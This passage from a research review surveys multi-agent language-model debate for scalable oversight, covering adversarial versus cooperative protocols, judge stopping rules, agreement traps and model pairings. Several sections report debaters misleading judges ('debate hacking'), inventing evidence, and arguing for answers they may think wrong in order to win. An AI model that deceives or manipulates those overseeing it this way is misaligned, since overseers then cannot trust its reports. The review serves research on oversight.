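| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 45.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 60.1 | 68.7 |

Consensus-seeking debate beat adversarial debate with every model, by 3.4 to 15.7 points. Its lead over self-consistency, which samples a model repeatedly, was at most 1.3 points, and with InternLM3 it was slightly behind. It also used more computation than self-consistency because each debater had to read the others' answers. On these tasks, cooperation mostly avoided the losses of adversarial debate and improved very little on self-consistency.

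Conflict alone can't explain the largest losses in accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy under adversarial debate fell from 75.0% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 74.4% to 76.4% for InternLM3. Some models may handle the assigned roles badly. Liang and colleagues' protocol is also only partly adversarial.

Earlier studies also raised doubts about the value of debate. By Chen and colleagues' account, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a single model with enough information in its prompt could match or beat debate, and Smit and colleagues (2024) found that debate could do worse than a single model using methods such as self-consistency. Zhang and colleagues (2025) added similar evidence. Later, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes before and after debates and found that debate always lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a collection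 of everyday reasoning questions.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates the effect of reading another model's argument from the effect of trying again. Copies of one model either debated, reconsidered their own answers in isolation, or received irrelevant text in place of the other copies' arguments. All three methods did much better than answering once. With Qwen2.5-7B, isolated self-correction scored 66.7% and debate 60.7%, a statistically significant difference. With Llama 3.1 8B on difficult arithmetic problems, debate (39.3%) and self-correction (41.0%) were too close to tell apart, and the other copies' arguments helped no more than irrelevant text.

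The evidence against debate isn't uniform, however. Qian (2026), reviewing earlier work in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, reports that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) compared debate with self-consistency at equal budgets and found that debate did better at some budgets and self-consistency at others. Most of the negative results also involve copies of one model, which can learn little from each other. Chen and colleagues got their lead over voting with two different models, and their collaborative protocol did worse than a single model when both debaters were GPT-4o-mini.

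### Results that favour adversarial roles

Some comparisons favour adversarial debate. Besides the four-call AIME result and the two conditions with expert questions, it came first when M3MAD-Bench tested the model InternVL3-14B on MathVision, a collection of mathematics problems with images. It solved 37.2% of the 500 problems, seven more than the best cooperative method, which solved 35.8%. Adversarial debate also did better than disagreement resolution when stronger models judged the expert questions, though by less than four points.

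*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports more favourable results overall. Debate generally beat single models across three benchmarks, and one of the methods tested had an affirmative side, a negative side and a moderator. But when the model Pixtral filled all three roles, it did worse than Pixtral alone on two of the benchmarks. Because the baseline was a model working alone, part of the gain from debate may come from extra attempts.

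Adversarial roles can help when the judge is able to recognise the decisive point, because a debater that can't concede keeps defending a correct answer. In one puzzle, GPT-4o and Claude had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7. Disagreement resolution and adversarial debate both led to the right answer. In the adversarial version, Claude had to defend that answer throughout, and repeatedly challenged GPT-4o to produce a complete solution. In the fourth round, Claude pointed out that 3 × 7 + 3 uses only three of the four numbers. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, cited this fault when it ruled for Claude.

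The three direct comparisons also leave out the conditions in which adversarial debate has done best. Khan and colleagues found their large benefit when the judge couldn't read the story and the debaters used best-of-16 sampling. None of the three hides a text from the judge, and in the test on expert questions each adversarial debater wrote only one argument per turn. The comparisons are good evidence against using adversarial debate when the judge has the same material as the debaters, but they don't show that cooperative debate would do better when the judge can't see the evidence.

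Nearly all of these comparisons use models well behind those of late 2026. Qian tested newer ones, including three versions of GPT-5.6, but only on 50 opinion questions. Changing the instructions from friendly to hostile cut the share of replies that expressed strong agreement from 71–96% to 10–19%. Yet in more than 92% of cases, a debater's last answer was the same as its first. If newer models change their answers as rarely on factual questions, cooperative protocols will produce fewer mistaken concessions but also fewer corrections, and more disagreements will reach the judge unresolved.

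## Why an exchange stops making progress at the judge's ruling

A judge may rule too early, while a debater still has a decisive reply to make. The judge may also pick a winner without settling the point in dispute, because the loser never has to accept the winner's argument. Or the debaters may have stopped influencing each other several rounds before the ruling. These problems need different remedies. Letting the debate run longer can prevent a premature ruling, but it won't help debaters who no longer respond to each other.

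### A ruling that comes too early

In Liang and colleagues' 2023 protocol, the judge can end the debate after any round in which it sees a solution. Suppose the judge in the price example reads the opening statements and accepts A's claim that a cut and a rise of the same percentage cancel out. B then cannot ask A for a starting price at which this works, and the wrong answer stands because the protocol has no appeal.

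Stopping too soon is usually a worse mistake than continuing too long, because the judge cannot undo it. If the debaters must keep their sides, a judge who continues unnecessarily uses an extra round but can still rule correctly afterwards.

The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study had a small incentive to stop, because each extra round cost them 0.05 points. For a well-calibrated judge who gives one of two answers a probability *p*, the expected score before that cost is

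*p* log₂(*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is −1 at 50% and about −0.95 at 63%. An undecided judge therefore gains from another round if it is likely to move them to at least 63% confidence in either answer, which is a small shift for a useful reply to produce. The greater danger is that one opening statement makes the judge wrongly confident, because they then see little reason to request a reply.

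### A verdict that leaves the dispute open

An adversarial debater never gains by revising its answer, because its reward depends only on the verdict. Conceding a point before the ruling can only hurt its chances, and nothing it writes afterwards can change the result. In the price example, the judge can rule for B while A still maintains that ordinary shoppers would read the sentence differently. A reader of the transcript can't tell whether A had an answer to B's multiplication or ran out of rounds.

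For oversight, this may not matter, because a correct verdict gives the judge the answer it needs whether or not the loser agrees. An open dispute matters more when someone wants to find out why a verdict was wrong, or when later questions depend on the same crux. If the next question is about a price that falls and rises by 30%, A and B will start again from the same disagreement. In training, however, the verdict becomes a reward that can change how a model argues next time, provided that its attempts don't all get the same verdict.

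### Both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether debaters become less confident when an opponent argues back. The study used ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, with both sides writing at the same time. After each speech, the debater bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

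The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. The table shows the average bets and the share of debates in which both sides finished with a bet of at least 75%.

| Debaters | First bet | Last bet | Both sides at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
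| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Only one side can win, so well-calibrated bets should average 50%. Instead, the average rose in every condition. Seeing the opponent's bet made almost no difference, even though both sides should have inferred from two high bets that at least one of them was wrong.

Prasad and Nguyen call simultaneous high confidence a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong. Each debater bets just after writing a speech, before either has seen the other's latest one, so both could reasonably believe they were ahead in a single debate. But the unseen speeches can't justify an average confidence of 83%.

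People are overconfident too. In an earlier study that the paper cites, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. Their estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8 for the models' first bets against different opponents. The researchers suggest that people adjust more to the circumstances.

These results show that debaters don't treat an opponent's reply as a reason to expect defeat. The debaters weren't necessarily repeating themselves, because a debater can become more confident while making new arguments. The debaters also bet on winning rather than on being right, and policy motions have no agreed right answer. A debater might believe its side is wrong and still expect to persuade the judge.

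### What extra rounds add

If debaters stop influencing each other, further rounds should add little. In some of Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell as adversarial debates got longer. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.4% with four model calls to 47.4% with eight, then recovered only to 56.4% with 16. On AIME, adversarial debaters solved five problems with four calls but only one with either eight or 16.

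Something in the longer exchanges must have led the judge away from right answers or prevented it from giving a usable one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the debaters' messages become less informative with each round, which they call "babbling accumulation", but this can't be the whole explanation. A judge could ignore messages that only lacked information and do about as well as before, and Qwen2.5-7B alone solved about 90% of the same problems.

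Repetition is an unlikely cause, because near-verbatim copying appeared mainly in consensus-seeking debates. Adversarial debates contained more invented evidence and overconfident claims, which a judge is more likely to mistake for reasons. The partial recovery at 16 calls also doesn't fit a steady accumulation of empty messages.

The number of calls only roughly indicates the number of rounds, but a separate test on error detection varied the rounds directly. Adversarial debate performed worse with more rounds, while collaborative debate remained stable. Extra rounds had smaller effects in Khan and colleagues' and Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Long adversarial debates therefore risk worse performance, especially with weak models, but the drop on GSM8K may be that large only in that set-up.

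Cooperative exchanges can also quickly stop changing. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model evaluated other models' answers, read one another's reasoning and revised their judgments. The paper calls these copies judges, but they act as debaters because they argue with each other. On JudgeBench, a collection of difficult comparisons between answers, at first the number of copies that were right varied widely from question to question. By the second round, usually all seven were right or all seven were wrong.

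There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from extra rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) cites a result that beliefs in an ordinary debate between models form a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. A debater with a 60% chance of being right now has, on average, a 60% chance after the next round. Debaters change their minds, but the corrections and new mistakes cancel out unless something in the protocol favours corrections. If nothing does, a later ruling would be no more accurate on average than an earlier one.

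### When the debaters agree before the judge rules

In the *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* experiments, nearly all exchanges ended in agreement before the judge appeared. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking often agreed on the first turn, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually took longer and fell into more agreement traps.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted all but two of the answers that GPT-4o and Claude agreed on, so its check made little difference. The accuracy figures imply that its final answer was wrong on 149 of the 367 questions they discussed, or 41%. In nearly all of these cases, it had adopted a wrong answer that both models agreed on.

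GPT-4o-mini was poorly equipped to catch these mistakes. Without help, it answered only 11% to 25% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection and the pair of debaters. The debaters' stated confidence would not have helped either. Judging by its scores, GLM-4.6 must have reported high confidence on about 97% of its switches to the right answer and 96% of its switches to the wrong one. The paper converts high, medium and low confidence into probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and reports the average squared difference between these and the outcomes. For GLM-4.6, this average was 0.068 when it switched to the right answer and 0.549 when it switched to the wrong one, close to the 0.0625 and 0.5625 that constant high confidence would give.

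Accepting every agreement was still a sensible policy for such a weak judge, because the debaters agreed on the right answer more often than on the wrong one. But under this policy, the search for mistakes ends when the debaters agree, whether or not the judge has ruled. The researchers leave for future work what a more active judge could contribute.

### Choosing when to stop

A fixed limit on rounds is simple, but it doesn't depend on how the exchange is going. Tillmann describes one alternative, by Yin and colleagues (2023), in which a debater leaves the exchange as soon as it gives the same answer twice. This saves computation, but a debater that repeats a wrong answer may leave before reading the argument that would have corrected it.

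Hu, Tan and colleagues instead stop when the group's performance no longer changes. After each round, a program does the following:

1. It counts how many of the seven debaters are right on each question.
2. It fits a curve to these counts, allowing for one group of questions on which the debaters mostly succeed and another on which they mostly fail.
3. It compares the curve with the previous round's.
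4. It stops the debates once the difference has stayed below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds.

The difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

*D*ₜ = max |*F*ₜ(ψ) − *F*ₜ₋₁(ψ)|,

where ψ is a debater's chance of being right and *F*ₜ(ψ) is the estimated probability, in round *t*, that this chance is at most ψ. A threshold of 0.05 means that no point on this curve may move by five percentage points or more. Waiting for two stable rounds guards against a temporary lull. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on one collection, the difference fell below the threshold by round three, rose again, and settled only from round six onward.

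Across 22 combinations of models and question sets, this rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds instead of ten. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point in 18 combinations and did not change in the other four. Most of any benefit from debate therefore came before the exchange settled.

A debate can reach a stable result that is still worse than having no debate. Seven copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, when they voted without debating, but settled at 73.7% when they debated. The stopping rule correctly detected that further rounds would change little, but the debate had already lowered accuracy. As the paper describes it, applying the rule also requires knowing which judgments are correct, and the rule sets one stopping point for a whole collection. An engineer could use it to decide how many rounds to allow on similar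 questions, but it doesn't help a judge determine whether a particular new debate is finished.

Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, train one model, the moderator, to decide when to stop each debate and what final answer to give. Two debaters, with no assigned sides, answer a question and then revise their answers for up to five rounds. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the latest answers, then either asks for another round or stops the debate and gives a final answer. The researchers also test the two decisions separately.

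The moderator learns by trial and error from questions with known answers. It is rewarded for following the output format, for deciding correctly whether to stop or continue, and for giving a correct final answer. It should stop if at least one debater currently has the right answer, and otherwise continue. In the price example, the moderator should stop as soon as B answers "4% lower", even though A disagrees, and then choose B's answer. Waiting for agreement would give A a chance to persuade B to change it.

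This training involves a trade-off, because a moderator that stops the debate sooner gives the right answer less time to appear. Llama 3.1 8B was tested on 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. With an untrained moderator, the right answer appeared at some point before the debate stopped on 385 questions, but the moderator failed to choose it on 77 of them. The trained moderator usually stopped sooner, so the right answer appeared on only 351 questions, but the moderator failed to choose it on just 15. Overall, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.2%.

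The researchers then separated the two skills. The table gives the unweighted average accuracy across the study's five question collections, again with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who decides when to stop | Who gives the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained moderator | Untrained moderator | 52.7% |
| Fixed at three rounds | Trained moderator | 51.9% |
| Trained moderator | Majority vote | 52.3% |
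| Trained moderator | Untrained judge | 54.1% |
| Trained moderator | Trained moderator | 57.3% |

Neither skill helps much alone, which suggests that a good stopping point depends on who will make the decision. A moderator that can recognise a correct minority answer can end the debate while the debaters still disagree. If a majority vote decides, two debaters have to continue until they agree, because different answers would tie.

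The gains over simpler methods are uneven. On GSM8K, the full system solved 83.8% of the problems, while one copy of Llama 3.1 8B reasoning step by step solved 83.4%. A smaller moderator, Llama 3.2 3B, did better than an untrained judge on three datasets but worse on the two harder mathematics datasets. It may have learned when to stop the debate without being able to identify the correct solution.

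### Rulings that change the rest of the debate

Debaters can respond to the judge's ruling only if the judge intervenes during the exchange, so a better stopping rule doesn't give them that chance.

Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, tested a judge that silences a debater. Three models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and gpt-oss-20b, estimated the effect of 20 world events on US inflation over two rounds. After the first round, Mistral 7B ranked the debaters. Higher-ranked debaters then tended to speak earlier, and the lowest-ranked one had to stay silent. The study measured agreement as

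1 − (variance of the final estimates / variance of the first estimates),

with negative values counted as zero. Ranking and silencing raised this score by 0.29 compared with a similar protocol that had neither.

But the score may rise even if no debater is persuaded. Suppose the first estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the judge silences the debater with the highest. If the other two repeat their estimates and the final variance includes only those two, the variance falls from 0.127 to 0.0025, for a score of 0.98. The study didn't measure whether the estimates were accurate, so it doesn't show that the judge silenced the right debaters. In the price example, if a third debater shared A's mistake, silencing B would produce immediate agreement on the wrong answer.

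Giovannelli and Kent use an adjudicator whose assessments feed into the debaters' next revisions. Their system is meant for questions without settled answers, on which better reasoning could in principle overturn any position. Each debater keeps a structured record of its thesis, its claims and the evidence and assumptions behind them, and revises this record after every exchange. Claims have strengths between 0 and 1, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. By default, the strength of the whole thesis is

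average claim strength × *n* / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of claims.

This gives a debater a reason to concede. Three claims with a strength of 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. If a successful challenge reduces the evidence for one claim to 0.2, that claim's strength can't exceed 0.2 either, and the thesis falls to 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. Withdrawing the damaged claim raises the thesis to 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. An ordinary adversarial debater has no such reason to abandon a lost point. A weakness of the formula is that a debater can raise its score by adding more claims of the same strength, even if they contribute nothing new.

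In these experiments, changing the adjudicator's standards of logic and ethics changed which positions the debaters moved toward. This suggests that interventions during a debate can redirect it. But the topics have no agreed answers, so the experiments can't show whether the debaters moved toward the truth.

A simpler design would let the judge announce a provisional verdict, with reasons, and let both debaters reply before the final ruling. In the price example, the judge could explain that it favours A because equal percentages seem to cancel out, and B could then address that mistake. The judge could also rule on disputed points one at a time, marking a point "unresolved" when neither side has made its case, or withhold an overall verdict. This would show a human reader where the disagreement remains. But a judge could decline to rule too often on difficult questions, so researchers would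 need to report how often it declined as well as how often it was wrong.

Provisional verdicts could also help a debater defend a false answer by showing it which of its arguments had worked, so that it could repeat them. If debaters could choose their sides, they might adopt the judge's view, as models often did in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study when they knew what the judge believed.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing debaters a provisional verdict. The idea that debaters would make more progress if they could answer the ruling therefore rests on the protocols' rules and on indirect evidence, which is mixed. In Prasad and Nguyen's study, telling debaters that their chance of winning was 50% made their bets far more realistic, so outside information about their prospects can affect them. But they may only have repeated the number, as o3-mini apparently did when all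 its first bets were exactly 50%. Questions can reveal a judge's doubts, but when Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters, they found no change in the judges' accuracy.

A direct test would compare three groups of debates with the same questions, models and number of rounds. Debaters would see the judge's real provisional verdict in the first group, a randomly chosen verdict in the second, and none in the third. If only the real verdict improved the final ruling, the gain would come from the information in the verdict rather than from the interruption.

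## How the choice of debating models changes the result

A debate protocol that helps one pair of models can harm another, even with the same judge and number of rounds. The debaters' accuracy matters because a debate seldom produces a right answer that neither debater had at the start. Their errors also have to differ, because neither can correct a mistake that both make. When they disagree, the debater with the wrong answer has to change it while the other keeps its own. Good calibration would help both debaters do this. If model A reports 55% confidence and model B reports 95%, and these numbers match how often each is right, A should defer to B.

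### Which pairs gain

Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfect referee between two models would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, with larger reductions for models from different companies. These reductions are weak evidence of how much the partner knows, because the questions have only two possible answers. A partner that guessed at random would be right on about half of the better model's errors, and the referee would remove those too. The range measures how often the models differ, but it doesn't show whether a judge could work out which of them is right.

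Collaborative debate produced much smaller gains. GPT-4o-mini, whose average F2 was 81.0 alone, gained 2.6 points from debating Llama 3.1 70B and lost 1.5 from debating Mistral Small. Llama scored 77.3 alone and Mistral Small only 62.4, so Chen and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the partners are about equally good and that the gain shrinks when one is much weaker. However, Llama gained 2.5 points from debating the much weaker Mistral Small, about as much as GPT-4o-mini gained from debating Llama. Mistral Small may have caught errors that Llama missed, or it may have led the pair to flag more responses, which F2 rewards.

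The two models also had different strengths. Llama was better than GPT-4o-mini at checking claims against evidence (82.3 against 78.7) and much worse at deciding whether a question was answerable (62.5 against 75.1). Using the better model on each task, without debate, would give an average of 82.2, so nearly half of the pair's gain over GPT-4o-mini could come from relying on the right model for each task. Debate is still useful for this if nobody knows in advance which model to rely on. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini have the same strengths, and in a single run they scored 80.9 with collaborative debate, compared with 82.2 for one copy alone.

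### Why one adversarial pair did so badly

The lowest average score in the same experiments was 24.9, from an adversarial debate between GPT-4o-mini, which also acted as judge, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 and DeepSeek-R1 74.1. The debate score comes from a single run. For two other pairs with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the single run was about 6 and 9 points below the ten-run average, so this pair's typical score may also be somewhat higher, though still very low.

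Chen and colleagues describe this as severe "debate hacking", meaning that the debaters misled the judge. DeepSeek-R1 probably did not simply talk a weaker judge into accepting its own view. On the maths task, the F1 and F2 scores imply that GPT-4o-mini alone flagged 129 of the 140 responses as faulty and DeepSeek-R1 alone flagged 89. After the debates, the judge flagged only 34, far fewer than either model had.

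Unnecessary debates explain part of the fall. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini caught 85 of the 87 faulty responses and DeepSeek-R1 caught 74, so both must have caught at least 72 of them. After the debates, the judge flagged only 30, so at least 42 faulty responses that both models had caught went unflagged. The protocol caused this by making one debater argue that the response was fine. That rule can't explain the whole fall, because it applied to every pair and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.4 against Llama.

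GPT-4o-mini's role as judge probably matters too. Its adversarial scores were poor with every partner: 61.2 against a copy of itself, 56.4 against Llama and 34.0 against Mistral Small. When Llama replaced it as both debater and judge, the score against DeepSeek-R1 was 57.0. This swap changed both a debater and the judge, so it doesn't show which change helped.

DeepSeek-R1 also seems to be a poor partner in adversarial debate. It produced the lowest score against both GPT-4o-mini and Llama, and did so again under Liang and colleagues' protocol. Greater ability can't be the reason, because Mistral Small came second lowest in all four comparisons. Both models flag fewer responses than GPT-4o-mini or Llama when working alone, so they may argue more convincingly for "no error" or weakly for "error". Counting how often each debater won when defending each answer would test this. The collapse probably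 has several causes: unnecessary debates, a judge that readily accepted "no error", and a partner that made that verdict more likely.

In this example, which model is better also depends on the measure. On the maths task, GPT-4o-mini had the higher F2, but DeepSeek-R1 alone classified 80% of the responses correctly, compared with 67% for GPT-4o-mini. Collaborative debate between the two was less accurate than DeepSeek-R1 alone on that task, at 75%, but more accurate than either model alone on the answerability task, at 63% compared with about 59% for each.

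### Weaker members in a group

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of debate between small models, describes using different underlying models as the most consistent source of gains in the literature. Tests with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters support this less strongly. *The Cost of Consensus* paired Llama 3.1 8B with either Qwen2.5-7B or Ministral 3 8B, and the mixed teams did worse than the best same-model team in six of eight comparisons. On GSM-Hard, a set of difficult arithmetic problems, debate between Qwen and Llama scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for debate between copies of Qwen.

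The mixed team also fell behind when its members only reconsidered their own answers, so much of the loss probably came from including Llama rather than from exchanging answers. Li and colleagues likewise found that groups of three different small models mostly failed to beat the best same-model group. This is a demanding baseline, because choosing that group in advance requires knowing which model is best.

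*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* measures the effect of debate on a mixed group more directly. Three debaters followed Du and colleagues' consensus-seeking procedure for two rounds, and a majority vote decided the answer. The experiment used five samples of 100 questions from each collection. The table shows the vote's accuracy before and after the debate.

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
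| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral 7B | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama 3.1 8B, one Mistral 7B | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama 3.1 8B, two Mistral 7B | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
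| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Mistral was by far the weakest model. When it joined copies of one other model, accuracy fell after debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. In groups of GPT-4o-mini and Llama, accuracy fell in three comparisons and rose in three. Many of the changes are small compared with their margins of error, but the losses when Llama debated Mistral on MMLU are not. The group with one of each model is an exception, since it improved on both MMLU and GSM8K.

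Some of these losses may depend on how the vote treats ties. With one GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Mistral, the vote before the debate was right on 90.2% of the GSM8K problems. A majority for the right answer requires at least one copy of Mistral to be correct. Mistral alone solved 34.2% of the problems, so at least one of two copies could be correct on at most about 68%. Many of the other correct results must have been ties that went to GPT-4o-mini. Because the vote already favoured the best model, debate could improve the result only slightly, and it could make the result worse if it led the two copies of Mistral to agree on a wrong answer.

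Debaters in the study changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other debater shared it, and some that kept it in the first round abandoned it in the second. On GSM8K, Llama abandoned right answers much more often than either GPT-4o-mini or Mistral, so this tendency doesn't simply decrease with ability. Telling the debaters that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

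### Which answers a model gives up

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tested two pairs of models, and the results show how much a pair's success depends on which answers its members give up. In both pairs, the stronger debater was initially right on about 65% of the disputed questions. Moving from adversarial debate to disagreement resolution raised accuracy by 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

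The first four columns of figures in the table give each type of move as a percentage of a model's moves. The last two are calculated from them and show how often the model gave up a right answer and how often it gave up a wrong one.

| Model | Kept right answer | Switched to right | Switched to wrong | Kept wrong answer | Gave up right answers | Gave up wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
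| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 50.3 | 36.1 | 7.8 | 86 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 24.9 | 22.5 | 44 | 49 |
| GLM-4.6 | 15.1 | 43.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 59 | 69 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 44.2 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 27 | 48 |

GPT-4o switched answers almost every time, so its 50.3% is less impressive than it looks. Kimi's most common behavior was to keep a right answer. GLM-4.6 also switched often, but was somewhat more likely to do so when it was wrong.

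Suppose Claude starts with the right answer and GPT-4o with the wrong one. Claude has a 44% chance of giving up the right answer and GPT-4o has an 87% chance of adopting it, so the chance that they swap answers on the first turn is about 38% (0.44 × 0.87). If they swap, GPT-4o has an 86% chance of giving up the right answer on the next turn and Claude has a 51% chance of keeping the wrong one, so the chance of an agreement trap on that turn is 44%. With Kimi and GLM-4.6 in the same positions, a swap is half as likely, and GLM-4.6 is more likely than GPT-4o to keep the right answer afterwards.

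If the rates stay the same on every turn and question, and the debaters act independently, repeating this calculation until they agree gives a final accuracy of about 57% for GPT-4o and Claude and 69% for GLM-4.6 and Kimi, close to the measured 56.5% and 67.6%. Differences in how selectively the models revise are therefore enough to explain why disagreement resolution worked better for GLM-4.6 and Kimi. Part of the difference in gains, however, comes from GLM-4.6 and Kimi starting about six points lower with adversarial debate.

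### Revising before and after taking a position

A model's willingness to revise also depends on when it sees its partner's answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum. The models chose from five verdicts, and each debate ended when they agreed or after four rounds. The disputes have no established right answers, so the study shows how readily models revise but not whether they should.

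When two models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of the disputes against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of disputes. These percentages include disputes on which the models agreed immediately and had nothing to revise. Among the disputes on which GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 9%.

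GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models answered in sequence. If Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement after one round. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, about 40% did, fewer than the 66% that agreed when both answered independently. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's statistical model, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a verdict were multiplied by 8.3 if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and by 9.2 if it had seen another model give it earlier in the same round. For Claude, the multipliers were 4.4 and 1.03. GPT-4.1 thus tended to follow another model if it hadn't yet taken a position, and to defend its position once it had.

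Prompts changed how often the models revised their verdicts, but not their ranking by revision rate. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to value consensus as much as correctness, all three revised more often, but GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible and agreement did not become more common. Models that revise often don't necessarily reach agreement easily. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest revision rate, 45%, but often changed its verdict without adopting its partner's. It failed to agree with its partner in 28% to 31% of debates, compared with 8% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B.

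The researchers acknowledge that newer models may behave differently. Qian's 2026 tests included GPT-5.6, and the debaters rarely changed their answers to opinion questions. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly in simultaneous debates, but opinion questions can't show whether newer models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

### Whether confidence helps debaters choose

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* attributes the success of GLM-4.6 and Kimi partly to better calibration. But GLM-4.6 almost always reported high confidence, whether it switched to a right answer or a wrong one, and Kimi's scores follow much the same pattern.

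If the models hardly ever reported low confidence, the scores imply that Kimi reported high confidence on about 91% of the moves that left it with a right answer and 86% of those that left it with a wrong one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 62% and 65%. Only Claude's figures differed much, at 72% and 54%, and it was in the less successful pair. The confidence that GLM-4.6 and Kimi reported was therefore little guide to which of them was right, and their advantage came from how they used each other's arguments.

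### Two reasoning models without a judge

The moves of GLM-4.6 and Kimi suggest that some models can benefit from an exchange with little help from a judge. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) tested this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The second is a Qwen2.5 model that is smaller than the full DeepSeek-R1 and was trained on its reasoning.

The debates covered all 10,112 yes-or-no questions in CLadder, a dataset about cause and effect. Each question asks about a statistical association, the effect of an intervention, or a counterfactual (what would have happened if something had been different). One of the two models, chosen at random, answers first, and the second looks for flaws in its reasoning. If they agree, the debate ends. Otherwise the first model may defend or revise its answer, and if they still disagree, the second has the last word.

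Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4%, and the distilled model's from 78.0% to 87.5%. On counterfactual questions, the gains were 8.8 and 12.1 points. So the stronger model also benefited, although its partner started out six points less accurate. The two final figures can't cover the same questions, because the models failed to agree on only 148 (1.5%), too few to produce a two-point difference. Each figure presumably covers the debates that model opened, which would mean that the first answer still had some influence on the final one.

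When the models disagreed, debate corrected wrong first answers far more often than it overturned right ones. The distilled model gave in more readily, while Qwen3 was better at defending right answers. Part of the difference may come from the length of their replies. Qwen3's debate replies had a median length of 739 characters, compared with 249 for the distilled model, and 23% of the distilled model's replies had 100 characters or fewer. The distilled model's private reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's, so it often considered an argument without sharing it with its partner.

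Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, since both models were about as confident when wrong as when right, although the first speaker had been prompted to be confident. They were also more likely to concede when their opponent was confident, and they often became more confident after conceding. The corrections must therefore have depended largely on the arguments, or on Qwen3 being more accurate and more persuasive.

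Vamosi and Forkert report one of the more encouraging results for cooperative debate, but they tested only one pair of models on one collection of questions. They mainly compared accuracy before and after debate, without giving either model the same amount of extra computation to check its own work. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a partner.

### Models without instruction training

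All the debaters above had further training after they learned to predict text, and this training probably affects more than how readily they agree. Khan and colleagues warned that it tends to make the models they tested honest, so their results may not apply to deceptive models.

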